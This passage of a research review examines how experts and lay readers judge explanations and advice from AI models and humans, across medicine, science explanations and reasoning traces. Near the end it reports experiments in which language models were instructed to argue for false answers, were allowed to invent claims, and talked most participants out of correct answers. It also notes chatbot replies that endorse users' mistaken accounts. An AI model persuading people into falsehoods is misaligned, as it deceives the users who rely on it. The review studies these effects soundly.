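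The result that best fits the different-features view is that lay readers found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate (a correlation of −0.37) and more complete (−0.38). The detail that physicians valued seems to have made the answers harder for lay readers to follow. But lay readers did not trust the more detailed answers any less, so the result doesn't show that they trusted answers because they were easy to understand.

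Detail may also have impressed the physicians more than it should have. They gave ChatGPT its largest lead on completeness, and a thorough answer may look more accurate than it is. But a fuller answer to a medical question is often a better one, and the study measured accuracy only through the physicians' own opinions, so its data cannot show whether detail misled them. The answers were also short, so neither group had much reasoning to follow.

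### Lay ratings compared with expert labels

Several other studies use expert judgement as the standard for correctness and compare lay ratings with it. This can show what lay readers miss, but it can't detect experts' mistakes because it counts every expert judgement as correct.

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues used GPT-3, a model from 2020, to answer 150 questions from a telemedicine forum. Four physicians graded the answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. In the main experiment, 96 lay people each read ten answers, drawn from 30 high-accuracy GPT-3 answers, 30 low-accuracy ones and 30 that doctors had written on the forum. The participants did not know who or what had written each answer.

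The lay readers judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers, 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers valid. Their trust ratings followed the same order, at 4.26, 4.06 and 3.85 out of 5. If calling an answer valid counts as accepting it, the readers had a d′ of about 0.5 and a threshold of about −1.4 for the AI answers. They accepted high-accuracy answers slightly more often, but they accepted almost everything. With equal numbers of each kind, about 48% of the AI answers they accepted would have been low accuracy, compared with 50% if they had accepted them all. This probably overstates the harm, since the low-accuracy class included answers that most of the physicians had marked only as "maybe" accurate.

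The lay readers also found GPT-3's answers easier to understand than the doctors', so clarity may have persuaded them. But Shekar and colleagues found no significant differences between the three kinds of answer in length, emotional tone or a standard readability score. They also did not vary clarity while holding the content constant, so its effect is unknown.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examines in more detail what lay readers miss in emotional support. The researchers had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. They looked for replies that soothed the poster, reframed the situation, or endorsed the poster's account of what had happened and who was to blame. They worried most about endorsement, because a warm reply that takes the poster's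 side can strengthen a mistaken belief.

Two annotators from a university counselling programme coded 60 replies. A group of 94 US adults coded 90 replies, including those 60, with about three people reading each one. The annotators agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, and the majority of lay raters found 18 of them (60%). The table gives the corresponding figures for all three behaviours, along with the d′ and threshold calculated from them. A positive threshold means that raters were reluctant to mark a behaviour as present.

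| Behaviour | Marked when present | Marked when absent | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 41% | 1.31 | −0.43 |
| Reframing | 67% | 20% | 1.28 | +0.20 |
| Endorsement | 60% | 14% | 1.33 | +0.41 |

Lay raters were as good at telling whether a reply endorsed the writer's account as at telling whether it soothed. They missed more endorsement because they were more reluctant to call anything endorsement. Saying that they "cannot see" endorsement is therefore too strong, although 30 instances is a small sample, and the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The annotators found endorsement difficult too. Their agreement was 0.80 for soothing but 0.40 for endorsement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average lay rating agreed with the average annotator rating at 0.41. Averaging makes the lay raters look better in this comparison, since individual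 lay raters hardly agreed with one another, but the gap between trained and untrained readers still looks smaller than the 60% figure suggests.

Lay readers can also miss a feature without being drawn to it. Across the full set of almost 9,000 replies, friend-style replies contained more endorsement than therapist-style ones. If endorsement won people over, lay raters should have found the friend-style replies more helpful. They rated the friend style 2.87 and the therapist style 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference well within the margin Chi and colleagues had set in advance for treating the two as equivalent. The annotators did not rate helpfulness, so it is unknown whether endorsement would have put them off. Endorsement isn't always a fault, since some writers really have been treated badly.

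Lay readers were more critical in a study of technology-facilitated abuse, which means using phones, trackers or shared accounts to monitor or control a partner. For *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) collected 193 questions from online forums and the research literature and put them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots built for survivors of partner violence. Two researchers graded the replies and found that 81% were ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and that 60% lacked critical safety warnings. In eight cases, GPT-4o suggested a virtual private network to people worried about spyware on their phones. This protects data crossing the internet but does nothing about software already on the phone.

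The researchers then surveyed 114 survivors about how actionable the replies were. Some found them "overwhelmingly long" or hard to follow, and pointed to technical difficulties and costs. Length and technical detail counted against the replies here, although they can make text look thorough. Some survivors also objected that the advice ignored the danger that an abuser might escalate, which is the kind of safety problem the researchers had been grading for. The survivors may have had no training in computer security, but their knowledge of abusive partners made them better placed than most lay readers to notice that omission. Their ratings can't show how many would have trusted the bad advice, because useless advice can still be easy to act on.

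### When jargon makes an explanation more satisfying

Finding out what persuades a reader requires changing one feature at a time. Cruz and Lombrozo did this in nine experiments with 6,698 people, reported in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*. They wrote the explanations themselves, without a language model.

The researchers started with circular explanations, which restate the claim they are supposed to explain. For example, they explained a supposed link between scented candles and bladder cancer by stating that burning the candles changes how bladder cells replicate, leading to cancer. Another version added that the change affected "base excision repair", a way cells fix damaged DNA. They also wrote partial explanations, which gave some of the mechanism, and complete ones, which gave each step. Some versions added jargon to the plain text, and others replaced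 part of it with jargon. The table shows how much jargon changed ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon substituted | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Partial | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

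Jargon made explanations more satisfying only when they were circular. It generally made explanations harder to understand, although the drop of 0.10 for circular ones could be due to chance. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that lay readers noticed something missing from circular explanations without jargon, but assumed an unfamiliar term supplied the missing part when there was one. Made-up terms such as "dryholysis" had the same effect, so readers can't have been learning anything from the words. Jargon also made the source seem more expert, but it did so even for complete explanations, which it did not make more satisfying.

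The effect of jargon weakened when readers had to use the explanation. In one experiment, participants rated circular explanations and then tried to explain the phenomenon themselves. Their satisfaction with the explanations that contained jargon fell by 0.42 points, while satisfaction with the plain ones rose slightly. Asking participants a follow-up question that only a complete explanation could answer also reduced the advantage of jargon.

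This is good evidence that a surface feature can make lay readers think better of a bad explanation, but the effect is limited. Adding jargon raised the average rating of circular explanations from 2.8 out of 7 to about 3.5, still below the midpoint of the scale and well below the 4.4 that a different group gave to complete explanations in plain language. Readers can also find an explanation satisfying without accepting it. In several of the experiments, jargon made them more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true, which is a sensible reaction to an unfamiliar term.

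Cruz and Lombrozo point out that treating jargon as a placeholder can be rational, because someone else usually understands it. This justification is weaker for language models, which can produce a technical term with no explanation behind it. Lay readers in the dermatology experiments may have made a similar assumption when they followed explanations that dermatologists rated as poor.

None of the nine experiments tested experts, but Cruz and Lombrozo expect that better-informed readers might respond differently. In this example, a molecular biologist knows what base excision repair is, so she can see that naming it does not explain how candle smoke would disrupt it. But she also knows several ways in which a chemical might interfere with DNA repair, so she might make a mistake that a lay reader could not, filling in the missing steps herself and giving the explanation credit for them. Showing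 her the same circular explanations with and without the jargon would test this. Earlier work that Cruz and Lombrozo cite reports similar effects from adding irrelevant neuroscience and mathematics to explanations, so those features are worth testing too.

### Numbers and source labels

So far, the evidence mostly shows lay readers missing or tolerating things that experts noticed. It shows little about what persuades experts, because they either supplied the correct answers or did not take part. Two studies did expose trained readers to something other than content quality.

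*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) is the older and more relevant study. Its first version dates from 2021, before chatbots like ChatGPT. People with and without a background in AI watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and lava to fetch food for stranded explorers. The robots behaved identically but explained their actions differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another described its actions without giving reasons, and the third displayed only numbers estimating how good each available move was. Participants did not know what the numbers measured or which number belonged to which move.

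Ehsan and Riedl (2021) report in *Explainability Pitfalls* that both groups put unwarranted faith in the numbers. People with an AI background associated mathematics with logical thinking. They rated the robot as more intelligent even though they found it the hardest to understand, and many expected to be able to act on the numbers later. People without that background saw the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them. The same feature impressed both groups for different reasons, which differs somewhat from the view that different features persuade each group.

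This is the best evidence here that trained readers can still be swayed by surface features, and that training may even give them new reasons to be impressed. It still falls short of the test described earlier, because all three robots behaved in the same way, so there was no flawed conclusion to accept, and participants reported their impressions of the robots instead of deciding whether to follow them. Numerical estimates of this kind can also help a specialist who knows which move each one refers to, so hoping to use them later was not absurd, although Ehsan and Riedl argue that they would not have revealed why a move was good or bad. Finally, the AI group was trained in how such systems work, which is not the same as expertise in the subject that a model is reasoning about.

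Different kinds of experience with AI may affect trust differently. *Can AI Help Explain AI? (2026)* tested whether explanations written by a language model helped people interpret charts of how other AI systems reach their results. The explanations raised trust more among people who often used AI in everyday life. The trend was the opposite for people who had already used specialist tools for explaining AI. These results were exploratory, and the study measured reported trust but not whether that trust was justified.

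The other evidence on trained readers comes from a smaller experiment on source labels by Shekar and colleagues. Three of the physicians who had graded GPT-3's answers also graded the forum doctors' answers, knowing which were which. Six other physicians graded both sets without that information. These six found no significant difference in accuracy, strength or completeness between the AI's answers and the doctors', while those who knew the source rated the AI's answers lower on all three measures. Because the groups were small and made up of different physicians, part of the difference may come from individual standards.

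Labels also affected lay readers' trust. When the researchers randomly described the answers as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor with AI assistance, lay readers trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more under the doctor label. They showed no such effect for the low-accuracy answers. In this case the same feature shifted trust in the same direction for both groups, and it made the physicians harder to persuade. The physicians had some reason for suspicion, since they graded 44% of GPT-3's answers as low accuracy.

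## The view that experts reject sound model reasoning too often

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-3, so a physician who still trusts AI answers only as much as GPT-3's deserved will reject many correct ones. On this view, the typical expert mistake is to reject sound reasoning, and a lay reader who simply believes the model may end up better informed.

An expert may reject a model's sound reasoning because it contradicts her own wrong answer. She may also lose confidence in the whole argument after noticing small faults, such as a loosely used term or an irrelevant remark, even when the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

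### What would show overcorrection

To show that an expert has overcorrected, researchers need to know which of the model's answers were right, which ones she rejected, and how she would have done by accepting them. The simplest comparison is with a reader who accepts everything, whose accuracy is the same as the model's:

expert's accuracy = model's accuracy − correct answers she rejected + wrong answers she replaced with right ones

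Each term is a share of all cases. The formula assumes that an expert who rejects a correct answer gives a wrong one instead. If she rejects more correct answers than she corrects wrong ones, she would have been more accurate accepting every answer, like the strict reader in the earlier worked example once the model had improved. This test detects only clear cases, since an expert can gain from her corrections overall and still be somewhat too strict. It also treats all errors as equally harmful.

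An expert can rate advice poorly and still follow it, so low ratings do not show that experts reject sound reasoning too often. A small benefit from advice does not show this either, because the expert may already have been right. In the dermatology experiments, physicians gained slightly less from language-model explanations than from predictions alone, but the difference was not significant. Even a significant difference would not have shown that they rejected good explanations.

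Experts' stated willingness to use AI is no better evidence. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten UK radiologists staged lung cancers with a simulated AI system and said that explanations made them more willing to adopt it. If this view were right, we would expect the opposite, but stated willingness doesn't measure how often they would reject correct advice.

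### Good explanations with irrelevant neuroscience

Older research on human-written explanations seems to show that experts mark down sound ones. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by a good or bad explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble taking the point of view of someone who doesn't know it. The bad one just restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions also mentioned brain scans and "frontal lobe brain circuitry", which added nothing to the argument.

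The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The irrelevant neuroscience made novices and students more satisfied with the bad explanations but had no such effect on experts. It made experts less satisfied with the good explanations.

The experts' lower rating was reasonable, because the extra sentence made the explanation worse. It presented a brain region as the cause of an effect that the rest of the explanation had already accounted for. Participants also rated their satisfaction and did not have to accept or reject anything, so the lower rating does not show that experts rejected a sound argument because of a surface feature. The experts would have overcorrected only if they had gone on to doubt the real explanation.

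Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, repeated the study online with 430 people at six levels of expertise, from no high-school diploma to academic posts in neuroscience and related fields. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. In their statistical model, its effect falls steadily with training, reaches zero between a science degree and a neuroscience doctorate, and then turns negative. At the highest level, adding irrelevant neuroscience lowers the rating about three quarters as much as replacing a good explanation with a bad one. This figure is rough because the model assumes a straight-line trend and only 51 participants were at that level.

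Experts reacted more strictly to neuroscience, but they were not significantly better at telling good explanations from bad ones. On a scale from −3 to +3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20. Väth and colleagues point out that even some experienced academics gave high ratings to explanations that explained nothing.

People do not seem to need much expertise to mark down a good explanation for including irrelevant neuroscience, either. Between 2008 and 2022, Väth and colleagues also ran a classroom version with 887 biology and biochemistry undergraduates, using only the example about knowing a fact. On a scale from −2 to +2, the students rated the good explanation 0.83 on average without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it. The choice of example may partly explain this result, since ratings in the online study varied about as much between topics as between good and bad explanations.

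A larger study gives a more favourable picture of experts' judgement. In *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2019) recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences or philosophy to test whether expertise protects people from irrelevant details from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of a biological phenomenon. According to Väth and colleagues, these experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66, a gap of about 2.2 points, compared with 1.2 in an earlier study of non-experts by the same researchers. The comparison is loose because the two studies were separate, but experts who were merely strict would have rated the good explanations low as well.

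### Advice labelled as human or AI

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, came closer to measuring rejection. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a list of findings and a diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the participants read that it came from an AI system called CHEST-AI, and the other half read that it came from an experienced radiologist. For each participant, the advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. The wrong advice included plausible findings that supported the wrong diagnosis.

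Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from an AI rather than a human. The difference was about the same for right and wrong advice. The other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly. But whether the advice was labeled as AI or human had no significant effect on either group's diagnostic accuracy. Ratings alone would have suggested that experts were rejecting sound advice because of its source.

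The published figures also allow an estimate of how much right and wrong advice each group accepted. Among radiologists, 27.5% accepted both pieces of wrong advice and 28.3% rejected both, so on average they accepted about half of it. Their accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher when the advice was right, so they accepted about 90% of the right advice. The same calculation for the other physicians gives the second column.

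| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 90% | 75% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 50% | 62% |
| d′ | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Threshold | −0.65 | −0.50 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 66% |

Both thresholds are negative, so both groups leaned towards acceptance. The radiologists accepted more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, and their threshold was no stricter. This is better evidence that expertise helps people tell right advice from wrong than anything in the dermatology experiments, because both groups read the same advice about the same cases. However, the comparison is between specialists and other doctors, so it provides little evidence about patients.

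Someone who accepted every piece of advice would have been right in 75% of cases. The radiologists did better than that and the other physicians did worse. By this test, only the less expert group overcorrected. It rejected about a quarter of the right advice and lost more correct answers that way than it gained by rejecting wrong advice. The scoring was also generous, because disagreeing with wrong advice counted as a correct diagnosis whatever the physician proposed instead. With stricter scoring, the other physicians would have done even worse, and the radiologists might have fallen below 75% too.

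### Rejecting the source or the reasoning

Readers can reject an argument because an AI wrote it or because they find fault with its logic. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) separated these reasons by showing people the same sound and flawed arguments under different labels. The participants were 505 US adults recruited through Prolific, with only a brief introduction to logical fallacies. Each person rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. People had written all the comments with some help from AI, but the labels credited them to a human, an AI or one of two combinations of both. One group saw no label.

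The labels made little difference to the sound comments, which averaged 3.84 out of 5. They mattered for the flawed ones:

| Label | Mean rating of flawed comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| No label | 2.40 |

The raters did not rate sound reasoning lower because they thought it came from an AI. They were more lenient towards flawed reasoning when they thought a person had written it, and so they separated good arguments from bad much less clearly. The AI label seems to have had little effect, since ratings with it were close to ratings without any label.

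Nahar and colleagues did not test experts. Unlike their participants, the radiologists in the X-ray experiment gave lower ratings to both right and wrong advice when it was labeled as coming from AI. Some of the difference may come from the tasks. A reader can check a short argument for a fallacy without outside knowledge, but whether an X-ray finding is right depends partly on whether the person who reported it saw correctly, so the source is evidence about the finding. Repeating the fallacy experiment with specialists, using arguments from their own fields, would be useful.

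### Forecasters who discounted advice

The clearest case of experts losing accuracy by ignoring advice predates current language models. Gaube and colleagues cite this 2019 experiment, which involved 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 members of the public recruited online. Participants estimated a man's weight from a photograph and made three forecasts, about Tesla's car deliveries, sanctions in response to a cyber attack and the timing of Brexit. They then received a number as advice, supposedly from other people or from an algorithm, and could revise their estimate.

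The advice was the same whether it was labelled as human or algorithmic. Lay participants moved their forecasts further towards it when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professionals moved theirs much less than lay participants did under either label. The two groups were about equally accurate when the advice was labelled as human, but lay participants were more accurate when it was labelled as algorithmic, apparently because they used more of it.

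This fits the view better than anything in the radiology or neuroscience studies, but it is in some ways an odd example. The professionals also discounted human advice, so they seem to have been reluctant to take any advice. The advice was also not very good. It gave Tesla a 20% chance of passing its target, which Tesla narrowly missed, but it gave 12% to the cyber sanctions, which did happen, and 54% to the Brexit date, which Britain met. By the usual squared-error score, answering 50% to all three questions would have beaten the advice on average. Readers who could tell good advice from bad would have taken some of it and ignored the rest, so it is unclear how much the professionals should have accepted. The advice was also just a number, with no reasoning for them to reject.

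### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

A more recent experiment did give experts a language model's reasoning and recorded how often they followed it. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 US radiologists in late 2025. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published teaching cases from a short description and one or two scans, and typed an answer rather than choosing from a list.

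One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats. The standard format gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation. The differential diagnosis format listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each. The third format gave a step-by-step explanation of about 190 words leading to one diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues call this a chain of thought, but GPT-4 wrote it on request, and it is far shorter than many reasoning traces.

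The table shows how accurate GPT-4 was, how much each group gained over the radiologists without AI, and how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's. The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations. The differential diagnosis figures refer to the first candidate on the list.

| Format | GPT-4 correct | Gain in accuracy | Matched correct diagnosis | Matched wrong diagnosis |
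|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step explanations was statistically significant. These radiologists gave the correct diagnosis in more than 90% of the cases where GPT-4 did, and followed GPT-4 in fewer than a third of the cases where it was wrong. These figures are inconsistent with the view that experts habitually reject sound model reasoning.

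Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. It did help compared with the differential diagnosis, because radiologists who saw that format followed most of the wrong diagnoses. But radiologists who saw the standard output followed wrong diagnoses about as rarely as those who saw the reasoning. The step-by-step group's advantage over the standard-output group came at least partly from following more correct diagnoses, and from GPT-4 being right on one more case in 20. The advantage remained significant when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct. It disappeared when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, although this excluded many of the cases where help could matter most.

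It is also unclear whether the radiologists were judging the reasoning. When the diagnosis was right, those who saw step-by-step explanations followed it 91% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94% of the time if it was not. If experts were rejecting good conclusions because of small faults in the argument, the radiologists should have followed correct diagnoses less often when the explanation was flawed. Like the physicians in the dermatology experiments, they may have been checking the diagnosis instead.

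Even so, the radiologists narrowly fail the test for overcorrection. According to Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. In the step-by-step group, the radiologists failed to give between 6% and 9% of GPT-4's correct diagnoses, which lowered their accuracy over all 20 cases by 5 to 7 percentage points. They also departed from GPT-4 in about 70% of the cases it got wrong, or 14% of all cases. To make up for the loss, they needed the right diagnosis in up to half of those cases. They must have got too few right, because they finished below GPT-4's 80%, and they would have scored slightly higher by copying its answers.

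The harm from rejection may be smaller than this. Spitzer and colleagues counted only complete diagnoses as correct, so a radiologist who agreed with GPT-4 but left out the underlying cause would appear to have rejected its answer. GPT-4 may also do better on published teaching cases than on ordinary patients, though the researchers found no sign that it had memorized the cases. If it is less accurate in a hospital, the same caution could be justified there.

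Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists working within their own subspecialty gained about as much accuracy from the model's step-by-step explanations as the whole sample did. If overcorrection grew with expertise, they should have gained least. The study compared 57 general radiologists on all the cases with 66 subspecialists on cases that matched their field, such as neuroradiologists on brain scans. Some people belonged to both groups. The subspecialists gained about 13 points from step-by-step explanations (p = 0.003), about 8 from the standard output (p = 0.06) and 4 from the differential diagnosis (p = 0.35). Among the general radiologists, step-by-step explanations also did better than the differential diagnosis (p = 0.01), and their lead over the standard output narrowly missed significance. Gains in accuracy do not show directly how many correct diagnoses each group rejected.

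## The view that expertise alone gives little protection

In the X-ray experiment, the radiologists were better than the other physicians at telling right advice from wrong. Their advantage presumably came from practice at reading X-rays, which a medical degree does not guarantee.

On the view that expertise alone gives little protection, readers resist flawed reasoning because they already know the answer, judged the case before reading, or read the argument carefully. Training makes them more likely to know the answer, but a professional title doesn't guarantee any of the three. A cardiologist who asks a model about an unfamiliar drug and skims the reply between appointments may be only slightly less likely than her patient to accept flawed reasoning.

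Experts could do better than lay readers on average even if this view is right, because they know more answers. Testing the view properly would require problems that neither group can solve. If experts still rejected more of the flawed reasoning, without also rejecting more of the sound reasoning, their training would be protecting them by some means other than giving them the answer. Nobody seems to have run that comparison with trained experts, but several experiments test parts of the view.

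### Physicians given flawed recommendations

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a randomized trial of whether a language model's mistakes mislead physicians. They reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the physicians and inserted errors into three of the six for the rest.

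Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Scores averaged 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

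Those averages include three cases for which both groups had the same recommendations. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole difference comes from the other three, where the share of correct first diagnoses would have fallen by about 29 points, from roughly 90% to 62%. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who did was probably larger.

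Qazi and colleagues attribute the difference to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. But both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. If physicians working without AI would have diagnosed 62% of the three altered cases correctly, the flawed recommendations did no net harm, and the gap only reflects the help the other group got. If they would have diagnosed 80% correctly, the flawed recommendations lowered their accuracy by 18 points. The cases were written for the study, so it's hard to guess which figure is closer.

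The trial is still better evidence on this point than the dermatology experiments, in which physicians had so few correct answers to begin with that wrong advice could do little to lower their accuracy. The trial's physicians began with many more, and their accuracy fell when the advice was wrong, despite their medical degrees and AI training. The trial can't show whether lay readers would have done worse, because none took part, or whether the AI course helped, because every physician had taken it.

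### Self-rated expertise and willingness to think

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) directly compared people with higher and lower self-rated expertise. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor and answered them again. The advisor was usually GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct, and allowed to make things up.

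The models were very persuasive. In the last round of the first experiment, where the model always disputed the participant's answer, 82% of participants switched to false answers and 76% to true ones on questions they had been unsure about.

Participants rated their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. People with higher ratings answered more questions correctly in those subjects, but the models persuaded them about as often as anyone else (p = .40 for the three subjects together). In probability, people with higher ratings were slightly easier to persuade (p = .036), but with three subjects tested, this could well be chance.

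Jones and colleagues measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, in their first three experiments, and it did predict resistance to persuasion. A participant one standard deviation above the average was about 4 percentage points less likely to be persuaded. After correction for the number of traits tested, this result was not quite significant (p = .054), but the matching result for changes in confidence was significant (p = .009). In the dermatology experiments, scores on the three-puzzle test also predicted deference better than whether a participant was a physician or a student, though that measure of deference partly reflected diagnostic skill.

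Jones and colleagues suggest that expertise may protect people less than a willingness to think carefully about the argument does. However, their measure of expertise was weak. Each additional unit of self-rated expertise was associated with an increase in accuracy of less than two percentage points from a baseline of about 50% (a log-odds coefficient of 0.07). Only 3% of the ratings were "Advanced". The researchers had also chosen questions that people tend to get wrong, and average accuracy in the first two experiments was 49%, no better than guessing. If the self-described experts hardly knew more of the answers, there is little reason to expect them to resist a wrong one. The result is therefore more informative about people who feel fairly knowledgeable than about trained specialists such as physicists.

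The participants in the first three experiments were also undergraduates at one American university, and the fourth used American adults recruited online. None earned anything extra for a correct answer. They argued with a model in short conversations, averaging 1.2 minutes in the first experiment, rather than reading a reasoning trace. A model arguing for a position can adapt to a reader's objections, whereas a trace is fixed before she sees it.

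The result for need for cognition has a different problem, since it covers true and false arguments together. People who enjoy thinking may have rejected more of both, which would make them stricter but not better at telling sound arguments from flawed ones.

### Knowing the answer

The evidence that knowing the answer protects people is stronger. Jones and colleagues used all four experiments to estimate how often a model would persuade someone who disagreed with it. For people who were 50% confident in their original answer, the estimates are 83% when the model argued for the truth and 82% when it argued for a falsehood. For people who were 90% confident, the estimates are 77% and 60%. Discrimination between true and false arguments, measured by d′, therefore rises with confidence from almost zero to about 0.5.

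Confidence alone can't explain why some people kept their answers, because people who were 90% sure of a wrong answer gave it up more readily than people who were 90% sure of a right one. Those who were right presumably also had some understanding of the question. But people could not have told which group they were in from how sure they felt, since about 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

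This suggests that expertise could offer some protection. People resisted false arguments best when they were confident and correct, as real experts more often are in their own subject. But the protection would cover only questions whose answers the experts know, and even when people were 90% confident in a correct answer, the model talked them out of it more often than not.

Palod and colleagues studied knowledge of individual problems. They paid high-school graduates 25 cents for each correct judgement of DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from JEE-Bench, which is based on a very competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The table groups these judgements by how well participants had said they could solve each problem. It combines the study's five forms of explanation, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

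| Reader's claim about the problem | Judgements | Correct judgements | False trust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer immediately | 96 | 75% | 29% |
| Might solve it with more time | 468 | 57% | 42% |
| Cannot solve it | 420 | 55% | 49% |

Readers who claimed to know the answer did much better than the rest. Those who thought they might be able to solve the problem did hardly better than those who could not. This view predicts that result, since it holds that some competence in a subject is not much help without the answer. But a school leaver who thinks she could solve an engineering entrance problem is not an expert, and she may be wrong that she could solve it. A mathematician who needs more time to solve a problem may still be able to check each step as she reads.

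Even when readers claimed to know the answer, 29% of the AI answers they accepted were wrong. Some of these readers had probably made the same mistake as the model.

Palod and colleagues also compare the forms of explanation at each level of familiarity. They suggest that trace summaries were the most useful form for readers who knew the answer, because these readers were right 79% of the time with summaries and 64% with full traces. These percentages are consistent with 24 judgements with summaries and only 11 with traces, so the comparison means very little. Readers who knew the answer and saw no explanation were right 80% of the time.

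Jones and colleagues found little sign that an expert who keeps noticing a model's mistakes learns to distrust it, unless somebody confirms the mistakes. In their second experiment, participants never learned which answers were correct. A model that had argued for four wrong answers in a row won the final round 89% of the time, compared with 90% for a model that had been right four times. In the third experiment, the final question was the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. The consistently wrong model persuaded 48% of participants to change that answer when they had received no feedback, and 21% when they had.

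The participants without feedback had noticed some difference between true and false arguments, because they accepted fewer of the false ones in the earlier rounds. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. Experts who can look up the answer or wait for a test result get feedback that most lay readers lack, but experts who only feel that something is off may be in the same position as these participants.

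### Whether reasoning traces persuade without informing

If expertise gives little protection, it matters a lot whether the reasoning itself helps a careful reader. Palod and colleagues conclude that it doesn't. They call reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations "persuasive but not informative" because they make people accept more answers, whether or not the answers are correct. They make an exception for dual explanations, in which a model gives reasons why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong.

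The study's own figures do not fit that conclusion well. Palod and colleagues report recall, which is the share of right answers that readers accepted, and precision, which is the share of accepted answers that were right. Half of the AI answers were wrong, so the share of wrong answers accepted is

recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

For readers who saw only the answer, this gives 60.9 × 46.7 ÷ 53.3, or about 53%. For readers who saw the full trace, it gives 76.0 × 42.1 ÷ 57.9, or about 55%. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only two. Palod and colleagues also report the acceptance rates directly. In their figures, which differ slightly from these, the share of wrong answers accepted does not rise. The next table uses their figures, and d′ and the threshold are calculated from them.

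| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Trace summary | 66% | 51% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
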